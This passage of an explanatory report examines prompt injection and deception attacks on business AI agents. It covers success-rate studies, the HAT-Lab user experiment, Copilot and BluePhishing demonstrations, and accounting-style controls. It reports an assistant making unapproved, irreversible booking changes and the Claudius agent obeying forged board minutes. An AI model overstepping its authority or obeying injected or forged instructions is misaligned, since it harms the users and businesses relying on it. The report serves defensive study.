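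Every log in the chain can be accurate and still mislead an investigator. The orchestrator's log shows a summary task and a handover, the finance agent's log shows work from a known source, and the payment service's log shows a valid credential. To find the cause, the investigator would have to combine the history of who passed authority to whom with the history of where each piece of text came from. Surapani and colleagues treat these histories as separate graphs.

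The six steps are an illustration, and there are few measurements of this exact failure. The closest come from ConVerse, a set of tests by Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi that places malicious requests inside plausible conversations between agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cite its results as privacy violations in up to 88 percent of cases and security breaches in up to 60 percent. These are the worst results, and they cover only what one agent can persuade another to do, which is part of what goes wrong in a relay.

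### Overstepping with no attacker

On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an incident that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant carrying out a user's task made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

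The directorate describes this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It is less certain which permission the assistant used. A member's login should allow someone to book a class, but not to remove another member from a list. If the gym's system accepted both actions from that login, the incident was misuse within authority, made possible by careless permissions. If the assistant found a way around the system's checks, it exploited a software flaw. The directorate's advice covers both possibilities. It warns that agents may exploit vulnerabilities and urges online services to use appropriate authentication and scan their software. The notice relies on a news report, and one incident cannot show how often this happens.

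If the assistant made the changes through the member's account, the gym's log would probably look the same whether the member had asked for them, an injected instruction had prompted them, or the assistant had chosen them to complete its task. Someone investigating could find no evidence of an attacker and blame the member.

### The comparison with social engineering

OpenAI compares prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of people into revealing information or acting against their employer's interests. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

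OpenAI's March 2026 article recommends building the controls that a person would work under in the agent's position. For example, a customer service worker who can issue refunds will meet customers who lie or make threats. The employer expects some of them to succeed, so software limits how much the worker can refund and flags suspicious messages.

The article also divides an attack into a source, through which the attacker influences the agent, and a sink, where the agent can do harm. One of OpenAI's controls at the sink, Safe Url, is designed to detect when ChatGPT would send information from a conversation to a third party, and then either ask the user to confirm or block the transfer. OpenAI says most attacks of this kind fail earlier, because training leads the agent to refuse. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives no figures and covers only the attacks the company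 knows about.

The comparison works best for false business facts, since a clerk and an agent can both believe a well-informed lie. It works less well for hidden commands, and The Decoder, a technology news site, calls it misleading. David C's argument about confusable deputies is one reason to agree. A clerk who believes a supplier's false letter still knows it is not an order from the boss, but a language model has no firm boundary between information and instructions.

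Attacks on agents are also easier to reuse than attacks on people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took their most successful emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to assistants running other models. The emails worked 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, 89.3 percent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker can therefore test an attack privately on one model and then use it against many companies. This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice about limiting the damage, even if its comparison of agents to people is imperfect.

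### Will agents always fall for some attacks?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking legitimate requests. They extend contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, from information to actions. In the original theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. An attacker then succeeds by misrepresenting one of these factors so that the action would be appropriate if the claim were true.

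Their proof concerns what the agent can know. In a state of the world w, the agent observes

O(w) = (z(w), u(w)),

where z(w) is the evidence it has verified and u(w) is everything else it has read. Suppose that in state w₁ the supplier has really changed banks, and in state w₂ a criminal has sent an identical notice. If the agent has verified nothing that separates the two, then O(w₁) = O(w₂), and it must update the record with the same probability p in both. It carries out the fraud with probability p and turns away the honest supplier with probability 1 − p. Those two error rates always add up to 1, so better training can only exchange one error for the other.

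In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails making unverified claims to get an assistant running the same model to send a message its user had not authorised. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts and revised its email after each failure, with help from a judge that tracked which claims had worked. The attack succeeded in 96.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for unrefined emails. The attacker's first email worked 61.4 percent of the time, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user. The attacker had the assistant's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which an outsider might not have. The harm was limited to one unauthorised email in a simulation.

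The best reply is that verification can make the two states distinguishable. The proof does not show that an indistinguishable pair always exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that its existence depends on what the agent can check. An assistant that could check whether its user had sent the earlier message would defeat the most common trick in the experiment. The payables agent could wait while an employee phoned the supplier on a number already on file. The employee's answer would become part of z(w), so the two states would look different unless the criminal also controlled the phone.

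Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that attackers can invent an unlimited range of situations, while each check covers only some of them. This is a serious problem for an assistant with a broad job and no one to consult, but it matters less for a company that can name the few facts on which an expensive action depends. The company can also refuse when it cannot check, because refusing an honest request and accepting a fraudulent one rarely cost the same. Holding a genuine change of bank details for a day is usually much cheaper than paying a thief. The proof applies equally to a human clerk with the same evidence. It rules out an agent that acts on unverifiable claims, never turns away an honest request and is never deceived.

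### How often do injected instructions succeed?

Published success rates for injection vary widely, partly because studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes these differences and concludes that defences have partly reduced the risk. The number of attempts matters especially, since an attacker who fails with one email can send another.

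Dziemian and colleagues ran a large public competition for Gray Swan AI, a security company, with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts to attack 13 models, and could revise their text after seeing how a model responded. To win, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's answer to its user. All 13 models failed at least some of the time.

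Results for later models come mainly from their developers. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reported those for Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that older model from a separate Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks.

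| Model and setting | Attempts | Did attackers adapt? | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition | No fixed limit | Yes | 0.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition | No fixed limit | Yes | 8.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | Unclear | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | Unclear | 0% | VentureBeat |
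| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 and 200 | Unclear | 17.8% and 78.6%; 57.1% at 200 with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks typed into the chat | Unclear | Automated attacker; unclear whether it adapted | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |

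Claude Opus 4.5 looks very safe or quite unsafe depending on how attacks are measured. Single attempts by experts and beginners succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, while a strong attacker given 100 attempts succeeded at least once in 63 percent of cases. If each of those 100 attempts had succeeded independently at the initial rate of 4.7 percent, at least one would have worked about 99 percent of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so a company cannot work out its own risk from a single-attempt rate.

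The setting can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, most attackers with 200 attempts succeeded, even with Anthropic's added safeguards in place. GPT-5.6 Sol's very low rate applies to attacks delivered directly in the chat. OpenAI reported higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as they would for an agent reading a company's mail.

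Attackers in the competition could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages they would seldom have in practice. But each attack had only one turn to work, so the results do not cover an attacker who builds up to a harmful request over several messages. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest. A success rate of 0.5 percent means one success for every 200 attempts, and sending email costs an attacker almost nothing.

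Newer models appear to resist injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both developers are describing their own products, though the Gray Swan benchmark comes from outside Anthropic. The figures in the table predate the flagship models of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so they don't give rates for either. They also don't measure how often an agent would believe a false bank notice that contains no instruction.

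## How are employees attacked through agents they trust?

In agent-mediated deception, an attacker steers an agent into misleading the person who relies on it. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a 2024 demonstration in which Tamir Ishay Sharbat got Microsoft's assistant to alter banking information in an answer while citing the original file. The citation made the answer look trustworthy, and an employee would have had to open the file to find the change.

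### How it differs from phishing

In phishing, the attacker writes to the victim directly while posing as someone else. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which attacks through an agent differ. First, an employee who has delegated a task to an agent mostly asks whether it is done, whereas a stranger's email gives them reason to ask whether it is safe. Second, the false information comes from the employee's own assistant, so wariness of outsiders doesn't help. The contrast with business email compromise is weaker, because a familiar supplier's request is also a piece of work to finish.

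OWASP's list of ten agent risks includes a closely related one, human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). The list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained* notes that this is the only item on the list that treats the user's judgment as the target. It attributes the weakness partly to people's tendency to extend social trust to software that seems personable and to defer to apparent authority.

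ASI09 covers the finance operator who approves a fraudulent payment because of a false entry in an assistant's memory. Agent-mediated deception also includes people who act on an agent's advice without approving any of its actions, such as a manager who hires the candidate it recommends.

There is little public evidence of how often criminals do this. The OWASP announcement says its ten risks come from real experience and names an example for six of them, but not for ASI09. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* says that "invoice copilot fraud" has occurred in production, but it is a glossary entry from a company that sells a defence against such attacks, so it is weak evidence that they are common. Most of what researchers know about how people respond comes from experiments.

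### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with working email, CVs and code, and ran an experiment in it with 303 people. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Most were under 35 and used language models often, 89 percent had a university degree, and 39 percent worked in IT or other technical jobs.

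Each participant played a role, such as project manager, and completed three tasks with an agent in a session of about 40 minutes. The instructions encouraged participants to focus on the work and did not present it as a security test. The researchers planted an attack in every task. The nine scenarios targeted the agent's perception, memory or actions.

| Target | The agent's job | What the attacker manipulated | Result |
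|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advertisement | An odd spelling in the letter |
| Perception | Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV | A biased ranking |
| Perception | Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | A score that is far too high |
| Perception | Assess a programmer's code | A comment in the code | A flawed assessment |
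| Perception | Research a question | A web page | No further searching, and invented citations |
| Memory | Recommend a software library | A false guide in the agent's knowledge base | A malicious package |
| Memory | Book a health appointment and a flight | The separation between the two tasks | Health details in the flight booking |
| Memory | Answer email | An incoming message | Personal data sent out and the evidence deleted |
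| Action | Compare taxi fares | The description of a tool | Ten dollars added to a competitor's price |

In the hiring scenario, the participant asks the agent to choose the best candidate from several CVs. One CV contains a note, in a layer of the document that people cannot see, that leads the agent to credit the candidate with superior education and extensive experience in mathematics, which the job description lists as a priority. The agent is allowed to read the CVs and rank the candidates, so no permission check fails. A manager could discover that the praise has no basis by reading the CV closely, but would have used the agent to avoid that work.

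The agents ran on GPT-4o, where the attacks worked in 98.9 percent of preliminary runs, so participants had a consistent experience. The experiment therefore measures what people notice after an agent has been compromised, and does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed against a current model.

### How many participants noticed

Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Those who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" then described it. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, participants answered "Yes" or "Unsure" 8.6 percent of the time, and also correctly described how the attack worked 2.7 percent of the time.

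The first figure could include employees who found a spelling odd but did not suspect an attacker. They might still stop and check, which could prevent a loss. Identifying the attack would help them warn the company.

The paper presents these figures as shares of participants, but they seem to be shares of attacks, judging from its other numbers. It gives rates of 8.6, 20.0 and 25.0 percent for three groups that saw different warnings. If these were shares of participants, at most about 54 people would have perceived an attack, but the paper reports 85, or 28 percent of all participants. The group sizes are also inconsistent, at 101, 103 and 99 in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but most attacks went unnoticed however the figures are interpreted.

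Several features of the design affect what the low rates mean:

- No group worked with an honest agent, so the experiment cannot show how often people report something odd when nothing is wrong.
- Some attacks left participants little to notice. The mail agent, for example, deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply.
- The sample questionnaire asks whether anything seemed unusual and then reveals the manipulation. Anyone who read this before answering about another task had a reason to be suspicious, which could have raised the rates.

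The questionnaire also undermines the paper's claim that people recognise risky tasks but do not act more safely. Participants rated the medical attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3 percent of those attacks. But in the sample questionnaire, the severity question comes with an explanation of the attack, so the ratings measure how serious participants found the problem once they knew about it, not what they were aware of while working.

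### Which warnings helped

Li and colleagues assigned each participant one of three warnings. The table gives the percentage of attacks perceived with each.

| Warning | All participants | IT and coding professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| An alert that interrupts the work | 25.0 | 22.2 | 26.5 |

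Only 24 percent of participants who received the disclaimer noticed it. The interrupting alert worked best, but participants still missed three quarters of the attacks. Correct identification apparently rose from 2.7 percent with the disclaimer to 17.2 percent with the alert, although the paper labels these figures inconsistently.

The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. For cover letters, the perception rate was 6.3 percent with the disclaimer and 40 percent with the alert. For web research, it rose from 9.8 to 50 percent. The increase was smaller for travel prices (7.9 to 15 percent) and email (9.3 to 15 percent). Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and make the result easy to verify. For instance, an alert about a bank account would be more useful if it showed the old number, the new number and the source of the change.

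The experiment probably overstates how well the alert would work in practice, because the alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. A company would need software that could recognise such output, and if that software were reliable, it could often block the output instead. An alert also tells people that something may be wrong, so some may have answered "Yes" or "Unsure" only because they saw it.

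Warnings also had the unwelcome effect of making participants who missed the attacks more likely to report increased trust in AI. Some described the reminder or the alert as evidence that the system was well protected.

### Were experts easier to deceive?

IT and coding professionals perceived fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings. In the scenario with the malicious software package, they perceived none, compared with 8.1 percent for the others. When assessing a programmer's code, the rates were 9.1 and 13.5 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and assume that the agent produced it honestly.

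The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a general weakness among experts is thin. With three attacks per person, the rates for the disclaimer correspond to about 14 of 207 attacks for professionals and 33 of 342 for others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also gave the medical and coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the two groups did not face the same mix of attacks. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave no visible protection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the pattern holds for experts in medicine, hiring or finance.

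### Why people missed the attacks

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identify six patterns of thinking, which they call cognitive failure modes:

- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate on finishing the task and have no attention left for signs of an attack.
- Partial verification: they check the first few results and trust the rest.
- Utility override: they accept a risk because the agent is so useful.
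- Transparency preference: they take a warning as a sign of a good system and trust it more.
- Algorithmic adherence: they assume that an agent that performs well is also safe.
- Vigilance degradation: they check less after good experiences.

Li and colleagues argue that these patterns reinforce each other. People find the agent useful, check it less, see no obvious problems and eventually rely on its judgment instead of their own. Individual comments fit this account, but a single 40-minute session cannot show how habits develop. The researchers say that showing this would require following employees for weeks or months.

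In Li and colleagues' study, participants who had little trust in an agent's output noticed 23.2 percent of attacks, compared with 7.0 percent for those who trusted it more. They treat low trust as a predictor of noticing, but participants rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing something wrong may have caused the low trust.

Asking people about their confidence before the tasks avoids that problem, and their confidence made no measurable difference to how many attacks they perceived. People with low confidence in their ability to spot AI problems perceived 8.9 percent of attacks, and more confident people perceived 8.0 percent. A company would learn little about its exposure by asking employees how good they are at catching an agent's mistakes.

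### Does experiencing an attack make people more careful?

Li and colleagues recommend training people with simulated attacks, and report that over 90 percent became more cautious. That figure is the share who answered "Yes" when asked whether they would be more careful with agents in future. It covers only participants who had perceived an attack and had seen either the reminder or the alert, so it leaves out the people who missed the attacks, who most need such training. Li and colleagues did not test whether participants later checked an agent's work more often or caught more attacks.

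The stakes were also simulated, so a participant who chose the wrong candidate would not have to work with that person or explain the decision to an employer. Real responsibility might make people check more carefully, but employees who have used an agent for months without trouble might check less than someone trying an unfamiliar one. All participants rated the tasks at least moderately realistic, but those ratings don't show which effect is stronger.

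The average over these nine scenarios also cannot be taken as the rate at which employees in general would miss an attack. Five of the scenarios used injected instructions to corrupt what the agent perceived, only one targeted its actions, and none involved paying a supplier. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt to a particular employee.

### Following advice despite doubts

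In HAT-Lab, participants usually failed because they didn't notice that something was wrong. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) found that people may also follow advice they distrust. The researchers recruited 15 Windows users who were not security professionals and told them they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot.

Each participant set up a laptop for working from home. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock, and their order varied between participants. For the first three tasks, the chatbot used a model trained to give good advice. The researchers then secretly switched to a model trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a very short password or leaving the laptop unencrypted.

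Unlike the agents in HAT-Lab, this model had been tampered with. It could not change any settings itself. The participants changed them with their own access, so the computer recorded an authorised user weakening its security.

Lit and colleagues report that eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. They also report that participants used bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 affected tasks. These counts don't agree, because the eight had two affected tasks each, which would account for all 16 and leave none for the other four. By either count, participants often followed the bad advice.

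Participants distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 tasks and trusted it in 11, but they sometimes followed its advice despite distrusting it. One opened two firewall ports on its advice, yet said they would not trust a chatbot to give the average person accurate setup instructions. Another complained that it gave no good reason for its password advice, then chose a password made from the names of a person and a pet.

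Participants were better at spotting bad advice when they knew the subject. Most recognised that disabling the screen lock was a bad idea, but several accepted the advice to run more than one antivirus program because extra layers of protection sounded sensible. Accurate directions through the Windows menus also raised their trust, even when the advice was harmful. A compromised assistant could therefore gain credibility by giving accurate details that an employee can immediately check.

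The study had only 15 participants, and its design encouraged compliance. Participants had no internet access, so they could not look for a second opinion, and the instructions repeatedly told them to act on the chatbot's advice. The researchers also lost the full recordings of three participants' actions. The results show that doubt is not a reliable safeguard, but they do not show how often employees would comply at work.

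### Messages from a colleague's real account

A manipulated assistant can also deceive people who have never used it. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect who co-founded Zenity, demonstrated a tool called LOLCopilot. According to Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024), the tool could read a victim's internal email, draft messages in the victim's style and send them in bulk in the victim's name.

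The recipients would see a message from a colleague's real address, perhaps about something they had recently discussed. Checking the sender's address would not expose the fraud. The recipients trust the colleague rather than the agent, so this attack is closer to ordinary phishing than the HAT-Lab scenarios are.

The attacker had to get into the account first. OODA Loop's *Microsoft’s AI Can Be Turned Into an Automated Phishing Machine* (2024) emphasises this condition, and Zenity Labs labels the demonstration "post-compromise". Someone with a stolen account could already read its mail and write to its contacts, but Copilot made this faster and made it easier to imitate the account's owner. Bargury's demonstration showed what was possible in 2024, but it is not evidence that criminals used the tool.

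In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's later simulations, emails from outsiders got assistants running newer models to send messages their users had not authorised. If an assistant can also write to colleagues, an outsider could in principle use it for internal phishing without taking over the user's account. The simulations don't show that Bargury's original demonstration still works on Copilot.

An attacker can also get into an account by persuading its owner to grant access. Datadog Security Labs (2025) described a technique called CoPhish, in which an attacker creates an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio instead of manipulating an existing one. The agent's login button leads the victim to a malicious request for access. Expert Insights' *Warning As New Attack Uses Copilot Studio Agents For OAuth Phishing* explains that the attacker could then read the victim's mail and send further phishing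 messages.

### False agents that ask for permission

*BluePhishing* (November 2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes a more elaborate version involving Microsoft Entra, the service many organisations use to manage accounts and logins. Entra lets developers create an agent blueprint, a template that defines the permissions and settings of the agents made from it. Microsoft gives each blueprint a special permission to create agent identities, which are accounts for individual agents.

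*250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026) explains how an attacker could abuse this arrangement. The attacker prepares a blueprint in their own cloud account and sends an employee a link to Microsoft's genuine consent screen. If the employee agrees, Entra adds an object representing the blueprint to the company's system and automatically gives that object permission to create agents. The attacker then needs only the company's identifier and that of an employee to list as responsible for the agent. Proofpoint found that outsiders could learn both without breaking in.

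One approval could lead to up to 250 agent identities inside the company. The attacker never needs the employee's password, because the blueprint has its own credentials. The agents' access depends on who gave the approval and what they agreed to. An administrator can approve access for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can delegate only their own access. In Proofpoint's experiment, the agents read information about users and groups.

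In BluePhishing, unlike in agent-mediated deception, the attacker owns the agent and deceives the employee about what they are authorising. The employee also has a better chance of becoming suspicious than someone reading an assistant's answer, because they must decide on a consent screen whether to grant access. But the screen is Microsoft's own, so the common advice to check for a fake login page would not help. Once the employee agrees, the agent's requests can pass permission checks because the company has granted the access.

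No real victims of BluePhishing are documented. Antipov reports that Proofpoint had tested the technique only in an experiment and had no evidence of its use in real attacks. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also describes a demonstration by researchers. Fadilpašić's headline, *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (2026), attributes the technique to criminals, but Proofpoint's findings do not support this.

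Criminals already use an older form of this attack, with fake apps instead of agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported on such attacks and on Microsoft's plan to require an administrator's consent before outside apps could gain access. Proofpoint expected the change to hamper attackers considerably. Requiring an administrator's consent for agent blueprints should also give attackers fewer people to target, but one administrator's mistake could expose the whole organisation.

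A blueprint from an honest supplier can also be dangerous. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who adds a credential to a blueprint can reach every agent made from it, including those in other organisations. An employee who correctly judges that a supplier is genuine could therefore still expose the company if someone later compromises that supplier.

Proofpoint advises companies to restrict consent to outside blueprints, examine the permissions those blueprints request and watch Entra's logs for new agents being created. Reviewing permissions afterwards may not be enough, because in Proofpoint's tests the user permissions that agents inherited from their blueprint did not appear in Entra or in Microsoft Graph, the interface that administrators' software uses to query Entra.

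## Which business processes are exposed, and which of their safeguards still work?

Companies had to guard against improper changes to their records by authorised people long before they used agents. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that computer security had concentrated on a military problem, keeping secrets from people without clearance. Businesses worry more about fraud and error. Their clerks and buyers need permission to change records, so a business needs rules about how they may use that permission.

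### Rules for people who already have access

Clark and Wilson took two main ideas from accounting. The first is the well-formed transaction, a fixed procedure that changes records only in ways that keep them consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk cannot edit a balance directly, and one who records a cheque must also record a matching reduction in what the company owes.

The other idea is separation of duties, the rule that no actor may complete a sensitive transaction alone. Clark and Wilson give the example of a purchase. One person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises the payment after confirming that the earlier steps took place. An employee who did all four jobs could order goods from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery that never came and send the money to an accomplice, and the books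 would still balance. When the jobs are separate, the person recording deliveries would also have to lie for the fraud to work.

Computers usually cannot check whether goods are in the warehouse, so Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties to keep the records consistent with the outside world. They acknowledged that separation of duties fails if employees conspire.

Their model expresses each permission as a triple:

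(user, procedure, data items).

A clerk may therefore change the payments ledger through the payment-entry program but not through a text editor. An ordinary access list doesn't specify which program a user must go through. The model also requires any program that receives outside information, such as typed input, to either turn it into a valid record or reject it. Someone must certify that the program does this for every possible input before the company uses it.

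The payables agent from the earlier example is a procedure of this kind because it turns a supplier's email into an entry in the supplier record. Nobody can certify that a language model will handle every possible email correctly. A conventional program could guarantee that the new account number has the right format, but it could not determine from the email who owns the account.

### Procurement and payments

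Each step in a purchase produces a record that later steps rely on.

| Record | What it should establish | What later steps take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier record | Who the supplier is and where it banks | Someone confirmed the details with the supplier |
| Purchase order | What the company agreed to buy, and the price | The buyer had authority to order it |
| Delivery record | What arrived | Someone looked at the goods |
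| Invoice | What the supplier says the company owes | The invoice came from that supplier |
| Approved payment | The order, delivery and invoice agree | The account number is correct |

In the payables fraud, the order, delivery and invoice were all genuine, so comparing them would not reveal the fraud. The false account number came from the supplier record, which that comparison does not check. A company that separates ordering from paying is still exposed to this fraud if it lets one actor change bank details alone.

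The Five Eyes agencies' May 2026 guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, describes an invented case in which an attacker who has compromised a minor tool uses a procurement agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The agent trusts the tool, the contract and payment systems trust the agent's identity, and other agents trust its output. The organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and no alert goes off. The agencies blame excessive privileges, implicit trust and weak identity controls. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, it is also a problem that the same agent can change a contract and approve a payment under it. The contract is part of the evidence that a payment is correct, so an attacker who can alter both can make them agree, just as a dishonest employee could make a false delivery match a false order.

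### Customer support, refunds and account recovery

A support department usually verifies the customer's identity, looks up the account and makes a change, such as issuing a refund. The refund system relies on the support department to have verified the customer's identity. Verification is harder in account recovery because customers have often lost the password or the email address that would normally identify them.

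The same guidance contains a support scenario, also invented:

1. An organisation deploys an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information through internal tools.
2. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts.
3. An attacker compromises the scheduling component.
4. The agent continues to rely on permission decisions it stored earlier, so it can use sensitive account functions that should require a new check for each request.
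5. The attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, gains access to data and manipulates payments.

In this case, a later step relies on an earlier decision to grant permission, as well as on another component. A permission that was reasonable when the system started doesn't establish who is behind a request several hours later. The agencies recommend checking identity and authority for every request and keeping high-risk agents in separate parts of the network.

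Well-formed transactions would also limit the damage. A refund procedure could require a purchase, deduct any earlier refund and return money only to the card used to pay. An attacker who deceived the support agent could still trigger an undeserved refund, but could not choose where the money went. Similarly, an account recovery procedure could send reset links only to an address already on file.

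Other processes depend on similar trust. In hiring, for instance, a manager may rely on an agent's ranking without rereading the CVs.

### The Instagram account takeovers

A missing check on email addresses contributed to a large incident in 2026. Meta had introduced an AI support tool to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system did not verify that the address they gave matched the one on the account, so outsiders could get reset links for other people's accounts.

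Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the trick circulated on Telegram and that intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give a total of 20,225 affected people and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta called its Nebraska count an upper bound because some of the resets may have been legitimate, and the total is probably an upper bound too.

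It is debatable whether this was misuse within authority. The tool was supposed to send reset links, and it did, but Meta said the tool worked as intended and blamed a bug in separate code, which would make the incident at least partly an ordinary software flaw. In the attackers' video, as Krebs on Security describes it, the assistant accepted a request to link a new address to the account. In both versions, the system accepted a stranger's claim about an address without checking it against the existing record.

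Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, stopped attackers even after they had reset a password. It worked because the login step verified the customer's identity independently of the support tool.

### The newsroom vending machine

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and a startup called Andon Labs let an agent named Claudius run a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Claudius chose and bought the goods, set prices and talked to customers in the office chat. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes the three-week trial, in which Stern stocked the machine.

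The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Stern had to approve its purchases. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius and got it to announce a two-hour giveaway. Another told it to stop charging, citing an invented company rule, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which it gave away. It had started with $1,000 and by then was more than $1,000 in the red.

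The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could place individual orders of up to $80 without approval. Its supervisor was an agent called Seymour Cash. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, gave Claudius a forged document about the business's legal purpose and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and halted all for-profit sales.

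Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared fabricated. Seymour replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should accept no instructions until then. After more discussion between the two agents, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision and everything became free again.

The forged papers therefore worked, but the loss of more than $1,000 that Stern reports came from the earlier version. The article's headline gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* lists reported losses above the initial budget. None of these accounts gives a separate figure for losses from the forged papers.

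Anthropic had invited the journalists to try to break the system, and they had little reason to protect its profits. Stern's article reports that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent might have stopped following its priorities as its context window filled up. Both models are also much older than today's best, so the trial is poor evidence of how often a current agent would fail.

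This incident is better evidence about where to put a check. Seymour was right to be suspicious and asked for the right confirmation, but nothing made the agents wait for it. Ordinary software could have kept the prices locked until one of the four people confirmed the decision through their own account.

### How large is the older fraud?

Neither incident is a theft from a payables agent, but criminals have tried to reach agents through invoices. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that the security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails contained fake invoices for around $88,000, made-up earlier correspondence, the offer of a discount that was about to expire, and hidden instructions for any agent that might read them. Most went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The attackers were therefore targeting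 both people and agents, though this does not establish that any agent obeyed or that any company paid.

Losses from business email compromise, the version aimed at people, are much better documented. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints with $3 billion in reported losses, or about $123,000 per complaint.

The FBI links 135 of those complaints, and about $30 million of the losses, to AI, meaning that criminals used AI to write convincing emails or imitate voices. The report has no category for attacks on agents. The $3 billion is what criminals already obtain by corrupting the steps that companies now give to agents, but we can't tell from it whether agents make those steps safer or more dangerous.

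### Two-person release and call-backs

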